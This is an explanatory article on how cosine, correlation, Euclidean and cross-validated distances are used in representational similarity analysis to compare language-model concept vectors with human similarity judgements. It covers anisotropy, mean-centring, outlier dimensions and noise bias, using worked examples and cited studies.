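# Dissimilarity measures for comparing language-model concepts with human concepts

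## How distances are used to compare a model's concepts with human ones

A dissimilarity measure gives two things a number that is larger the more they differ. Researchers use such measures to test whether a language model organises concepts as people do. Most people place joy nearer to calm than to anger, and a robin nearer to a sparrow than to a chair. A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, and researchers can measure how far apart the lists for joy, calm and anger are. If the pattern of distances resembles the human one, the model and people share some conceptual structure. How strong the resemblance looks depends on the measure. Common choices are cosine distance, correlation distance, Mahalanobis distance, and the accuracy of a classifier that learns to tell two concepts apart, and these can give different results for the same model.

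### From texts to a concept mean

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state or activation vector. The length of this list varies by model. The eight models studied in *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) had hidden states of 3,072 to 5,120 numbers.

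Each hidden state belongs to one token in one text, which is too narrow to represent a concept. Researchers therefore usually compute a concept mean by collecting many texts that express the concept, taking one hidden state h from each text at a chosen layer, and averaging them: m = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n.

In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) used an elaborate version of this method to study 171 emotions in six versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in all. Because all emotions share the same topics, differences between their average vectors should not come from the subject matter of the stories. Hollowell read the hidden states about two-thirds of the way up the stack (layer 31 of 46 in the largest model) and averaged them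 over all tokens from the 50th onward to get one vector per story. Averaging the story vectors for each emotion gave one vector per emotion. Hollowell then subtracted the mean over the whole corpus, to keep only what distinguishes each emotion, and removed the directions that dominate emotionally neutral dialogue.

Each of these choices can change the result. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), a study of mathematical concepts, compared the hidden state of a text's last token with the average over all its tokens. It measured the probability that a text expressing the concept scores higher than one that does not, where 0.5 is guessing. After controlling for word statistics, the last token reached 0.59–0.64 and the average 0.76–0.80. The average also correlated more strongly with plain word statistics (a rank correlation of 0.55–0.67, against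 0.19–0.27 for the last token). The average seems to capture more of both the concept and the vocabulary that comes with it.

Studies also differ in how they get a vector for a single word. Schiekiera and colleagues placed each of 5,000 nouns in 50 natural sentences and averaged the hidden states at the noun. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) instead presents the word alone, as if a user had typed it, takes the hidden states at the word's own tokens, and subtracts the average over 100 baseline words. Earlier work put the word into a request ("Tell me about…") and used the hidden state at the last token.

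The choice of texts also matters. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) probed two models with two sets of stories, one written by each model. The emotion space as a whole looked much the same with either set, but the direction from unpleasant to pleasant depended on the stories, and Gemma's stories gave a cleaner one in both models.

Measurement noise, a common problem in brain research, is almost absent here. A person's brain responds a little differently each time the same picture appears, whereas a model returns the same hidden states each time it reads the same text. When Hollowell extracted one model's vectors a second time, they matched the earlier ones to about one billionth. However, different texts about the same concept give different hidden states, as two stories about grief do, and this within-concept variation plays the role that measurement noise plays in brain data. The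 "noise" in a concept mean therefore comes from which texts happened to be included.

### Why distances and not coordinates

The individual numbers in one model's hidden state have no counterparts in another model's, and a person who rates words provides no such list of numbers. Neuroscientists met this problem first, when they wanted to test computational models against brain recordings and nobody could say which unit of a model corresponded to which recording channel. The same difficulty arises when comparing two people, two species or two kinds of scanner. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed comparing the distances among activity patterns within each system instead of comparing the patterns directly.

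Researchers compare a model's concepts with human ones using representational similarity analysis (RSA). They first obtain one pattern per item in each system. For a language model, this is one concept mean per concept. Within each system, they then compute the distance between every pair of items and enter it in a dissimilarity matrix, often called a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) in the literature. Finally, they correlate the two matrices. Only the list of items has to be the same for both systems.

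Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, treat each item as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and the arrangement of the points defines the representation. They call the move from points to distances the "representational dissimilarity trick", because it removes the need to match neurons or units one by one, which can be difficult and usually takes a separate set of data. However, a matrix of distances shows how far apart two concepts are but not why. A model might place joy near calm because the people who write about them find both pleasant, or because the two words often appear in the same texts, and the distance could be identical in both cases.

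### An example with four concepts

A model whose hidden states hold only two numbers might have the concept means joy (5, 4), calm (4, 1), anger (0, 5) and sadness (1, 1). Straight-line distance is an adequate measure for this example. Joy and calm differ by 1 in the first number and 3 in the second, so the distance between them is √(1 + 9), or about 3.2. The same calculation gives the distances for the other pairs.

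| Model | joy | calm | anger | sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joy | 0 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| calm | 3.2 | 0 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| anger | 5.1 | 5.7 | 0 | 4.1 |
| sadness | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 0 |

Suppose a group of people rate how different these emotions are from each other on a scale from 0 (the same) to 10 (nothing in common), and their average ratings are as follows.

| People | joy | calm | anger | sadness |
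|---|---|---|---|---|
| joy | 0 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| calm | 3 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| anger | 8 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| sadness | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The diagonal is zero and the lower half mirrors the upper, so each table holds six informative entries. In general, n concepts give n(n − 1)/2 entries, which is 14,535 for Hollowell's 171 emotions. Correlating the model's six entries with the human six gives 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Many researchers correlate only the rank order of the distances. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) recommend this in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* because there is seldom reason to expect the two sets of distances to rise in strict proportion. The rank correlation here is 0.60, which is lower mainly because joy and sadness are the farthest-apart pair for people but only the third farthest for the model.

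Rotating the model's plane by a quarter turn moves joy to (−4, 5), calm to (−1, 4), anger to (−5, 0) and sadness to (−1, 1). This changes seven of the eight coordinates but none of the distances, so the comparison with people gives the same result.

Switching to cosine distance lowers the rank correlation with the human ratings from 0.60 to 0.03, even though the model, the four concepts and the people are the same. Cosine distance compares only the directions in which two lists of numbers point from zero and ignores how far away they are. Joy at (5, 4) and sadness at (1, 1) point in almost the same direction, so they become the closest of the six pairs.

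### Where the human numbers come from

Pairwise ratings like those in the example are the most direct kind of human data, but *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) notes that they scaled poorly, which led researchers to use larger datasets with other designs. Raters also use numerical scales differently, so one person's 7 can mean the same as another's 5.

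Forced-choice tasks avoid the need for a rating scale. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset in which people saw an anchor word and two others and chose which of the two was closer in meaning to the anchor. The dataset provided 2,539 usable triplets, each with at least 17 judgments. A model's choice is the word whose hidden state has the higher cosine similarity to the anchor's. The average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time, and several models matched that figure at their best layer. For the anchor *cat*, most people chose *meow* over *rat*, while every model without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) chose *rat*. The task does not specify whether closeness means shared features or association, so the majority answer depends partly on how people interpret the question.

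In the odd-one-out task, people see three items and pick the one that fits least. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* includes such judgments for images from a set of 1,854 object concepts, which form more than 1.7 million possible pairs. Researchers count the choices to build a matrix. In *From photos to sketches*, the similarity of two objects is the share of trials containing both in which people picked the third object as the odd one out.

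Typicality ratings record how good an example an item is of its category. A robin, for instance, is a typical bird and a bat an atypical one. The ratings rank the items within each category but don't give a dissimilarity for every pair. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three classic studies from the 1970s, with 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with more than 40 models. All the models grouped the items into categories well above chance. For most of them, however, the correlation with human typicality was below 0.2 when measured on input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words before any layer has run.

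Norms give each word a position on a few named dimensions. For emotions these are usually valence (how pleasant) and arousal (how intense). Researchers can compute a matrix of distances between these positions or compare the positions directly. Hollowell took each emotion's position along the two main directions of variation in the model and correlated those positions with published ratings, which covered 45 of the 171 emotions. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, started with a dissimilarity matrix, drew a two-dimensional map from it, and rotated and scaled the map to fit the human ratings. Their norms covered 17 of the 28 labels in their dataset of Reddit comments. Two dimensions also miss some differences between emotions. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and intense, so separating them sharply does little to improve a model's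 match with the ratings.

RSA was originally used on brain recordings, and Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) use it to compare such recordings with language models in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*. They used scans of 17 people who thought about 180 concepts, each shown as a word in a sentence, as a labelled picture, and as a word in a cloud of related words. They averaged the brain responses and the model representations over the stimuli for each concept, built a 180 × 180 matrix of correlation distances for each, and rank-correlated the lower halves. All 15 models matched the selected brain regions better than a shuffled baseline. They reported only the best layer and token-pooling method for each model, which inflates the scores somewhat, although they also used the best layer for the baseline.

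### Four demands on a distance

People who call a distance trustworthy can mean at least four things by it.

They may mean that new texts for the same concepts give nearly the same matrix. Hollowell tested something close to this by redrawing the stories 1,000 times. Across redraws, the correlation with human valence ratings had a standard deviation of about .003, and the correlation with arousal ratings had one of .009 to .023. These variations are small, but every redraw came from one corpus by one author, and *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* found that changing the corpus can alter the valence direction.

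They may mean that the estimated distance is right on average. The true value is the distance between the means of infinitely many texts. Any one estimate will differ from it, but the errors should cancel out over many samples.

Some comparisons also need distances with a meaningful zero and scale, so that zero means the model does not distinguish the two concepts at all and 4 means twice as far apart as 2. A rank correlation does not need this, but any claim about how much farther apart one pair is than another does. Distances can be in the right order without being the right size. Linhardt and colleagues found that choosing words by cosine distance often gave the same answer as the majority of people, but the ratio of the two distances was a poor guide to how divided people had been, with correlations below 0.4.

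A distance measure should also distinguish between pairs of concepts when all the pairs are far apart. Choi and Weber measured the distance between two emotions by decoding accuracy, the share of held-out texts that a classifier assigns to the correct one of the two. In Gemma 2 9B, the average accuracy over pairs was above 0.9 at every layer. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so most pairs fall in a narrow range where real differences in distance barely change the accuracy.

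A distance measure can give nearly the same value on every new sample of texts and still be wrong. Suppose a model treats two words as exact synonyms, so the true distance between their concept means is zero. Suppose also that each hidden state holds 4,000 numbers that vary independently from text to text with a variance of 1, and that each mean is taken over 100 texts. Each number in the difference between the two means then has an error variance of 2/100, and the 4,000 squared errors add up to a squared distance of about 80. Fresh texts will almost always give a value between 76 and 84. With 400 texts per word, the value would be about 20. A cross-validated distance, which multiplies the differences from two independent halves of the texts and sums the products, averages zero in this case. But it varies more, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 against 1.8 at 100 texts per word, and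 about half of its values are negative.

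## Cosine and correlation distance

For two concept means u and v with d numbers each, the formula for cosine distance is

cosine distance = 1 − (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (|u| × |v|)

where |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The fraction is the cosine similarity. Vectors that point the same way have a distance of 0, vectors at right angles a distance of 1, and vectors that point in opposite ways a distance of 2.

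Correlation distance adds one step. It subtracts ū, the average of u's own d numbers, from every number in u, does the same for v, and then applies the cosine formula:

correlation distance = 1 − Σ(uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / √(Σ(uᵢ − ū)² × Σ(vᵢ − v̄)²)

The fraction is the Pearson correlation. Adding 10 to every number in u changes the cosine distance but not the correlation distance. In a brain scan, a constant added to every channel means that a region responded more strongly overall, which researchers may want to ignore. In a language model, the meaning of such a constant depends on the design. GPT-2 subtracts each hidden state's average before a layer processes it, so correlation distance discards only what GPT-2's layers also discard. Gemma 2 and Llama rescale the hidden state but don't subtract its average.

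Rotating all the vectors together leaves every cosine distance unchanged but can change correlation distances, because the average of a vector's components depends on the choice of axes. In practice the two measures tend to agree closely. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) treat them as effectively equivalent for word vectors, based on earlier work.

### Two kinds of centring

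Correlation distance is easy to confuse with a separate step called mean-centring, because both subtract an average. In a table of concept means with one row per concept and one column per dimension, correlation distance subtracts each row's average from that row, while mean-centring subtracts each column's average from that column. Mean-centring therefore subtracts the average vector over all the concepts from each concept's vector.

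Only mean-centring removes the component that all the concepts share. Suppose each concept mean in a model is a shared offset plus a deviation specific to that concept.

| | dim. 1 | dim. 2 | dim. 3 | dim. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared offset | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Deviation for surprise | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Deviation for boredom | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Concept mean for surprise | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
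| Concept mean for boredom | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

The offset has length 3 and each deviation has length 1. The deviations are at right angles to the offset and to each other, so the cosine similarity between them is 0. But the dot product of the two concept means is 4 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 9, and each mean has a squared length of 10, so their cosine similarity is 9/10. The cosine distance is therefore 0.1, which makes the two concepts look nearly identical.

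Correlation distance also gives 0.1. Each concept mean averages zero across its four numbers, so subtracting that average changes nothing. Correlation distance removes an offset only if the offset is the same in every dimension, such as (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5). Subtracting the offset itself leaves the deviations, whose cosine distance is 1.

A large offset also undermines the main advantage of cosine distance, that it ignores length. When two vectors have the same length N, their cosine distance equals their squared straight-line distance divided by 2N². A dominant offset makes all the concept means nearly equal in length, so cosine distance becomes roughly a rescaled squared distance, and the lengths of the deviations matter again. With an offset of length 3, two concepts that deviate in the same direction, one by 1 and the other by 2, have a cosine distance of 0.035. Two concepts that deviate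 in opposite directions, by 0.2 each, are closer together, with a distance of 0.009.

### How large the offset is in real models

Anisotropy is this crowding of vectors around a shared direction. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures it with both the average cosine similarity of 10,000 randomly paired representations and the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. Both measures range from about 0, for vectors spread evenly in all directions, to 1. When the vectors are equally long, the first measure is roughly the square of the second.

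Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured the offset at each layer in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They averaged the hidden states of each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens in a corpus of web text. The length of the overall average gives the size of the offset, and the typical distance of a token's average from it gives the size of the deviations. The last column below gives the cosine similarity that two tokens would have if their deviations were unrelated, 1 / (1 + ratio²), where the ratio is the size of the deviations divided by the size of the offset.

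| Model and layer | Offset | Typical deviation | Ratio | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.12 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 166.3 | 78.6 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 0 | 25.5 | 78.3 | 3.07 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 51.4 | 55.8 | 1.09 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 14 | 114.5 | 72.3 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
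| Gemma 2 2B, layer 26 | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

GPT-2's last layer resembles the invented example. Raw cosine distances between unrelated tokens would shrink towards the end of the model, even if their deviations stayed just as distinct.

The offset also differs between models. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that unrelated questions had average cosine similarities above 0.90 in several Qwen models. The paper corrects for this by rescaling each cosine against the model's own random baseline. This makes models easier to compare, but it does not change how pairs rank within a model, so it cannot fix cases like the opposites above.

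Cosine similarity depends as much on the choice of vector as on the choice of model. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examined Mamba, a type of model that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, from cats to quantum mechanics, the final summaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. Averaging the model's outputs over each sentence's tokens instead gave an average similarity of 0.453.

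One proposed cause is that training a model to predict words keeps pushing the vectors of rare and unused tokens in a consistent direction, and the hidden states drift with them. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found that this cannot be the only cause. Models that read single characters or bytes have few rare tokens, yet they had high average cosines in at least one layer. The speech models they tested had an average of at least 0.2 in every layer. In some models, anisotropy did not rise and fall with the size of the offset, so an offset is the usual cause of high cosines but not the only one.

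An offset makes text length matter too. Averaging over more tokens leaves the offset intact but shrinks the token-to-token variation around it, so averages over long texts lie closer to the offset and to each other. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive the expected cosine for two unrelated texts of m and n tokens:

expected cosine ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n))

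Here ρ is the total variance of a token's hidden state around the offset, divided by the offset's squared length. They simulated vectors of 4,096 numbers with variance 1 and an offset of length 10, so ρ was about 41. The formula then gives 0.71 for two texts of 100 tokens, and 0.55 when one text has 100 tokens and the other has 30. In four models trained on computer code, the ratio of text lengths alone explained 52–75% of the variation in how close other programming languages seemed to Python. In Mistral-7B, a general language model, it explained 23% of the variation in cosine similarity between English and French versions of a sentence, and 33% for English and German. The same problem could arise with emotions if, for example, stories about grief ran longer than stories about surprise.

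### Mean-centring and its price

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, compare uncentred hidden states to the stars of a distant galaxy, which all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth, however far apart they are. When they clustered the hidden states at layer 6 of Pythia-160m, a small research model, the mean cosine similarity between cluster centres was 0.362 before centring and 0.002 after it. For DINOv2, a vision model, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001.

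The 0.362 is the informative number. Centring makes the vectors sum to zero, so their directions must largely cancel out, and a value near zero is almost guaranteed. A near-zero value after centring therefore doesn't mean that the clusters are unrelated.

Centring makes every distance depend on which concepts are in the set. If n concepts have unrelated deviations of equal length, the average vector contains a little of each deviation, and subtracting it gives every pair a cosine of −1/(n − 1). This is −0.006 for 171 emotions, which hardly matters, but −0.5 for three concepts and −1 for two. Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013), in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, point out that centring makes two conditions perfectly anti-correlated whatever the data. Researchers had sometimes interpreted negative correlations caused by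 centring as opposing patterns of brain activity.

The order of the pairs can also change. The table below shows the distances between the four emotions from the earlier example after centring on those four concepts, and again after adding rage at (0, 6) and fear at (0, 4), on either side of anger at (0, 5).

| Pair | People's rating | Raw cosine distance | Centred on four concepts | Centred on six concepts |
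|---|---|---|---|---|
| joy–calm | 3 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| joy–anger | 8 | 0.38 | 1.37 | 1.64 |
| joy–sadness | 9 | 0.01 | 1.92 | 1.40 |
| calm–anger | 7 | 0.76 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| calm–sadness | 5 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| anger–sadness | 4 | 0.29 | 1.02 | 1.45 |
| Rank correlation with people | | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.49 |

Centring the vectors raises the agreement between cosine distances and human judgements from 0.03 to 0.77, compared with 0.60 for Euclidean distance. Adding two concepts and recalculating the mean lowers it to 0.49, although the original four vectors are unchanged and the comparison still covers only their six pairs. The new concepts move the mean towards anger, which makes joy and sadness look more alike, and sadness and anger less alike. Centring does not affect Euclidean distances, because subtracting the same vector from two points does not change the distance between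 them.

Garrido and colleagues recommend skipping the step and working with the original data, except when all conditions share a very strong common pattern. Language models with random-pair cosines of 0.7 or 0.9 seem to fall under that exception. A sensible compromise is to estimate the offset from a fixed reference set that does not contain the concepts under study, as in the study described earlier that subtracts the average over 100 baseline words. The distances still depend on the reference words, but they stay the same when a researcher adds or drops a concept.

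### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Mean-centring fails when a few dimensions have a large spread as well as a large average. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, uᵢvᵢ / (|u| × |v|), so Timkey and van Schijndel could measure how much each of the 768 dimensions contributed in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, language models from 2018 and 2019. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension supplied more than 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. In XLNet's final layer, the top dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

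A dimension that is large but constant would raise all cosines by a similar amount, so the differences between pairs would come from the other dimensions. To test for this, they deleted the top dimension and recomputed the cosines for 500,000 token pairs. The new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones in XLNet's final layer and 5% in BERT's layer 11. In GPT-2's final layer, the figure was 82% after one deletion and 23% after three. Which token pairs counted as similar therefore depended on a few dimensions. These dimensions mostly tracked full stops and the first position in the text, and setting them to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet.

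They then compared the models with human ratings of similarity or relatedness for 4,577 word pairs from four collections, representing each word by its average over 200–500 Wikipedia sentences. The raw cosines matched the ratings poorly in the final layers, and earlier researchers had concluded that these layers lose general word meaning as they specialise in prediction. Standardising each dimension, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, improved the match nearly everywhere except in BERT's early layers. The late layers then did about as well as the middle ones, or better, so the earlier conclusion about which layers resemble people had depended on one to five dimensions. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions vary a great deal from word to word.

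Brzozowski and Chung object to standardising. They argue that the axes of a hidden state are arbitrary, so dividing by each axis's standard deviation adds the unjustified assumption that individual dimensions are special. The outliers weaken this objection because they lie along individual axes, which would be very unlikely if the axes were arbitrary. Adler and colleagues found that 10 of 768 dimensions in GPT-2, 25 of 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B and 53 of 5,120 in Qwen-3-14B had a typical size more than 15 times the layer's median. Standardising does, however, magnify dimensions that hardly vary, whether or not they carry any meaning.

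In newer models the most extreme outliers occur at particular tokens. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) use an established definition of a massive activation as a value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median magnitude. These values appear in a few fixed dimensions, usually at the first token or at punctuation. When the researchers replaced the massive activations in Llama 2 7B with zero, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.13 to 8,977, but it stayed at 5.13 when they used the average values instead. The model's predictions therefore depend on these activations being present but not on how they vary, so the activations carry almost no information about the text. Falcon 2 11B, however, got only slightly worse with zeros, and OLMo 2 7B had no massive activations.

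*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains why the first token is so prone to extreme activations. A token can normally attend to itself and earlier tokens, but the first token can attend only to itself. The attention step therefore applies the same transformation to it whatever the word is, moving it towards a direction that later steps amplify. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the resulting activations reach hundreds or even thousands of times the level of other tokens.

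One such token can dominate an average. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in short inputs and got cosine similarities of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words. Leaving out the first token fixed this, but a smaller offset remained. At layer 8 of Phi-3-mini, the baseline for random pairs was still 0.805, and twelve pairs of synonyms averaged only 0.689. Hollowell's emotion vectors exclude the first 49 tokens of each story, which avoids the problem at the start, but punctuation later in the text can still contribute to it.

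### The case for cosine distance

Once the offset and outliers have been dealt with, there are two good reasons to ignore length. First, GPT-2's typical deviation grows from 27 at layer 1 to 115 at layer 12, so straight-line distances grow with depth even when the arrangement of the concepts does not change. Second, each layer rescales hidden states to a standard size before using them, so much of what it computes depends on direction. However, cosine distance cannot distinguish concepts that differ only in strength. If a model represented irritation and rage as a short and a long vector in the same direction, their cosine distance would be zero.

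Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical argument that cosine similarity tracks conceptual distance. They treat a concept such as colour or date as a set of values with a distance d between them, for example the number of days between two dates. Each value corresponds to a vector of length 1 in the model. They assume that, for values close together, cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function g of d².

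Identical values have cosine 1, so for small d the cosine is roughly 1 − c·d², where c is the rate at which g falls at zero. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2·cosine, or about 2c·d², so a small conceptual distance d corresponds to a distance of about √(2c)·d in the model. Adding up many small steps gives the length of a path, so the length of the shortest path between two values along the surface that the vectors form is proportional to the conceptual distance. A researcher can therefore recover the conceptual distances, up to a choice of unit, without knowing g.

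They tested this on colours and dates, using an embedding model from OpenAI that turns a text into a single vector, and on the years 1900–1999 in GPT-2. They estimated path lengths by hopping between nearest neighbours. Path length and days apart had a correlation of 0.97 for dates, but the support was weak for colours. The years came out in almost perfect order, but the distances did not fit the number of years between them, because GPT-2 spreads recent years further apart. Measuring time on a logarithmic scale counting back from 2019, GPT-2's release year, raised the correlation to 0.99. They chose that scale after the plain one failed, so the 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks.

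This argument is too narrow to justify the usual practice of filling a matrix with cosine distances. It applies only to nearby values, and most pairs in a set of 171 emotions are not close neighbours. For dates far apart, the cosines did not fit the number of days between them. The argument also concerns vectors for one concept in isolation, whereas a concept mean includes the offset and everything else the texts have in common. The researchers got a good fit for colours and dates only after reducing the embeddings to a few dimensions, and the dimensions they dropped also contained clear structure. The test also requires a known conceptual distance, which they say could be hard to find for emotions.

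Two vectors can also share information when their cosine similarity is low. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) compared two vectors for each sentence from the models ELECTRA and DeBERTa, one averaged over all tokens and one from a special summary token. The two vectors were almost at right angles but performed nearly alike on a range of language tasks.

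Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, try to extend cosine distance to concepts that are far apart. They accept that its values become unreliable there but assume that the order of the distances is preserved, citing Modell and colleagues, whose argument establishes this only for nearby values. They compare differences between concepts, such as the step from icy water to boiling water, so anything the two concepts share cancels out. In Gemma 2 2B, they computed the cosine distance between every pair of steps, once for water words and once for the matching Celsius temperatures. The rank correlation between the two distance matrices was 0.62. Shuffling the labels still gave an average correlation of 0.31, because steps that share an endpoint resemble each other under any labelling, but only 5% of shuffles exceeded 0.41. Corresponding water and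 temperature steps were almost at right angles, with a mean cosine of 0.07, so comparing them directly would have missed the agreement.

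## Noise, sample size and cross-validation

Centring and outlier removal change which parts of a concept mean count towards a distance, but they don't remove the error from averaging a limited sample of texts. This error increases squared distances on average, as in the earlier example of two synonyms, and the increase is larger for concepts with fewer texts.

### Why a plug-in distance is too large

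A plug-in distance treats the estimated means as if they were the true ones. In one dimension of the hidden state, let a be the true difference between two concepts and e the error in the estimated difference. The plug-in distance squares their sum:

(a + e)² = a² + 2ae + e²

Over many samples of texts e averages zero, so 2ae does too. But e² is never negative, and its average is the variance of e. Averaging n independent texts with variance s² leaves a mean with an error variance of s²/n. The error variances of two separately sampled means add up, so the variance of e is s²/n₁ + s²/n₂. Summing over all dimensions gives

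expected plug-in squared distance = true squared distance + V × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where V is the within-concept variance summed over the dimensions. If the two concepts vary by different amounts, the last term becomes V₁/n₁ + V₂/n₂. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, derive the same result for brain recordings. The added term is the noise bias.

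Suppose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions with a variance of 1 in each, so V is 4,096, and two concepts have a true squared distance of 16. With 100 texts per concept, the bias is 4,096 × 2/100, or about 82, and the plug-in value averages 98, about six times the true value. With 100 texts for one concept and 2,000 for the other, the bias is about 43. With 2,000 for each, it is about 4. Reducing the bias to less than a tenth of the true squared distance would take more than 5,000 texts per concept.

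### Unequal samples and shared errors

Researchers who collect natural texts rarely get equal counts for each emotion, because people write about some feelings more often than others. Suppose the true squared distance between every pair of 171 emotions in a model is 16, and there are 2,000 texts for each emotion except grief, which has 100. The plug-in estimates then average 20 between pairs of the other 170 emotions and 59 between grief and each of them. Grief looks like an outlier only because it has fewer texts.

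Unequal text counts can also reverse the order of two pairs' distances. Two rare concepts with identical true means and 100 texts each have an estimated squared distance of 82 on average. Two common concepts with a true squared distance of 64 and 2,000 texts each have an average estimate of 68. This bias raises the agreement with human judgments if people also consider the rare concepts unusual, and otherwise tends to lower it.

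Cutting every concept down to 100 texts would give all pairs the same bias of 82, but it would discard most of the data. Sources disagree somewhat about whether a constant bias does any harm. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) says the bias should matter only when interpreting the relative sizes of distances or testing them against zero. This is right when the bias is constant, because adding the same number to every entry of a matrix changes neither the ranks of the entries nor their Pearson correlation with human ratings. But equal counts don't guarantee a constant bias. If stories about surprise have twice the variance of stories about boredom or calm, then at 100 texts each the bias is 123 for surprise and boredom and 82 for boredom and calm.

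The formula also assumes that the errors in the two means are unrelated. If stories about joy and calm share topics but stories about anger have different ones, the means for joy and calm share some error. That error cancels when the researcher subtracts one mean from the other, so the distance between joy and calm comes out too small relative to their distances from anger. Brain scanning has a similar problem. *Estimating dissimilarities*, part of the documentation for rsatoolbox, a Python package for RSA, notes that conditions recorded close together in time share noise and so look more alike.

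A simulation by Diedrichsen and colleagues shows that a small amount of shared noise can bias model comparison. They generated pure noise for four conditions, so every true distance was zero, and gave neighbouring conditions (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4) a noise correlation of 0.15. They then compared the fit of two models, one that grouped condition 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and another that grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. An unbiased method should pick each model half the time. With plug-in distances, the first model fitted better in about 77% of the simulations, because the shared noise had reduced the estimated distances between neighbours. With cross-validated distances, the two models won equally often.

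### The cross-validated distance

The cross-validated distance introduced earlier removes the bias without the researcher having to know how large it is, because it multiplies differences from two independent halves of the texts. In one dimension, with an error of e in the first half and f in the second, the product is

(a + e)(a + f) = a² + ae + af + ef

Both errors average zero, so ae and af do too. The term ef also averages zero, because e and f come from different texts and a positive e is as likely to occur with a negative f as with a positive one, so only a² remains on average. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam, 2016) gives this proof for any number of parts, with each part's difference multiplied by the average difference from all the others.

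A cross-validated estimate can be negative. Suppose a model does not distinguish two concepts, and the estimated differences in two dimensions are (0.3, −0.1) in one half of the data and (−0.2, 0.2) in the other. The products sum to −0.06 − 0.02 = −0.08. A true distance cannot be negative, so Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, use the looser word "dissimilarity", which covers estimates that fall symmetrically around zero when the true distance is zero. Researchers should leave negative entries in the matrix, because replacing them with zero would remove the downward errors and keep the upward ones, which brings back a positive bias.

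An estimate that averages zero for identical concepts lets researchers test whether a system distinguishes two things at all. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam applied such a test to scans of one person's left motor cortex, which mainly controls the right hand. The distances between activity patterns were significantly above zero for all 10 pairs of right-hand fingers, but for only 6 of the 10 left-hand pairs. Plug-in distances would have been positive for every pair, whether or not activity in this region differed between fingers.

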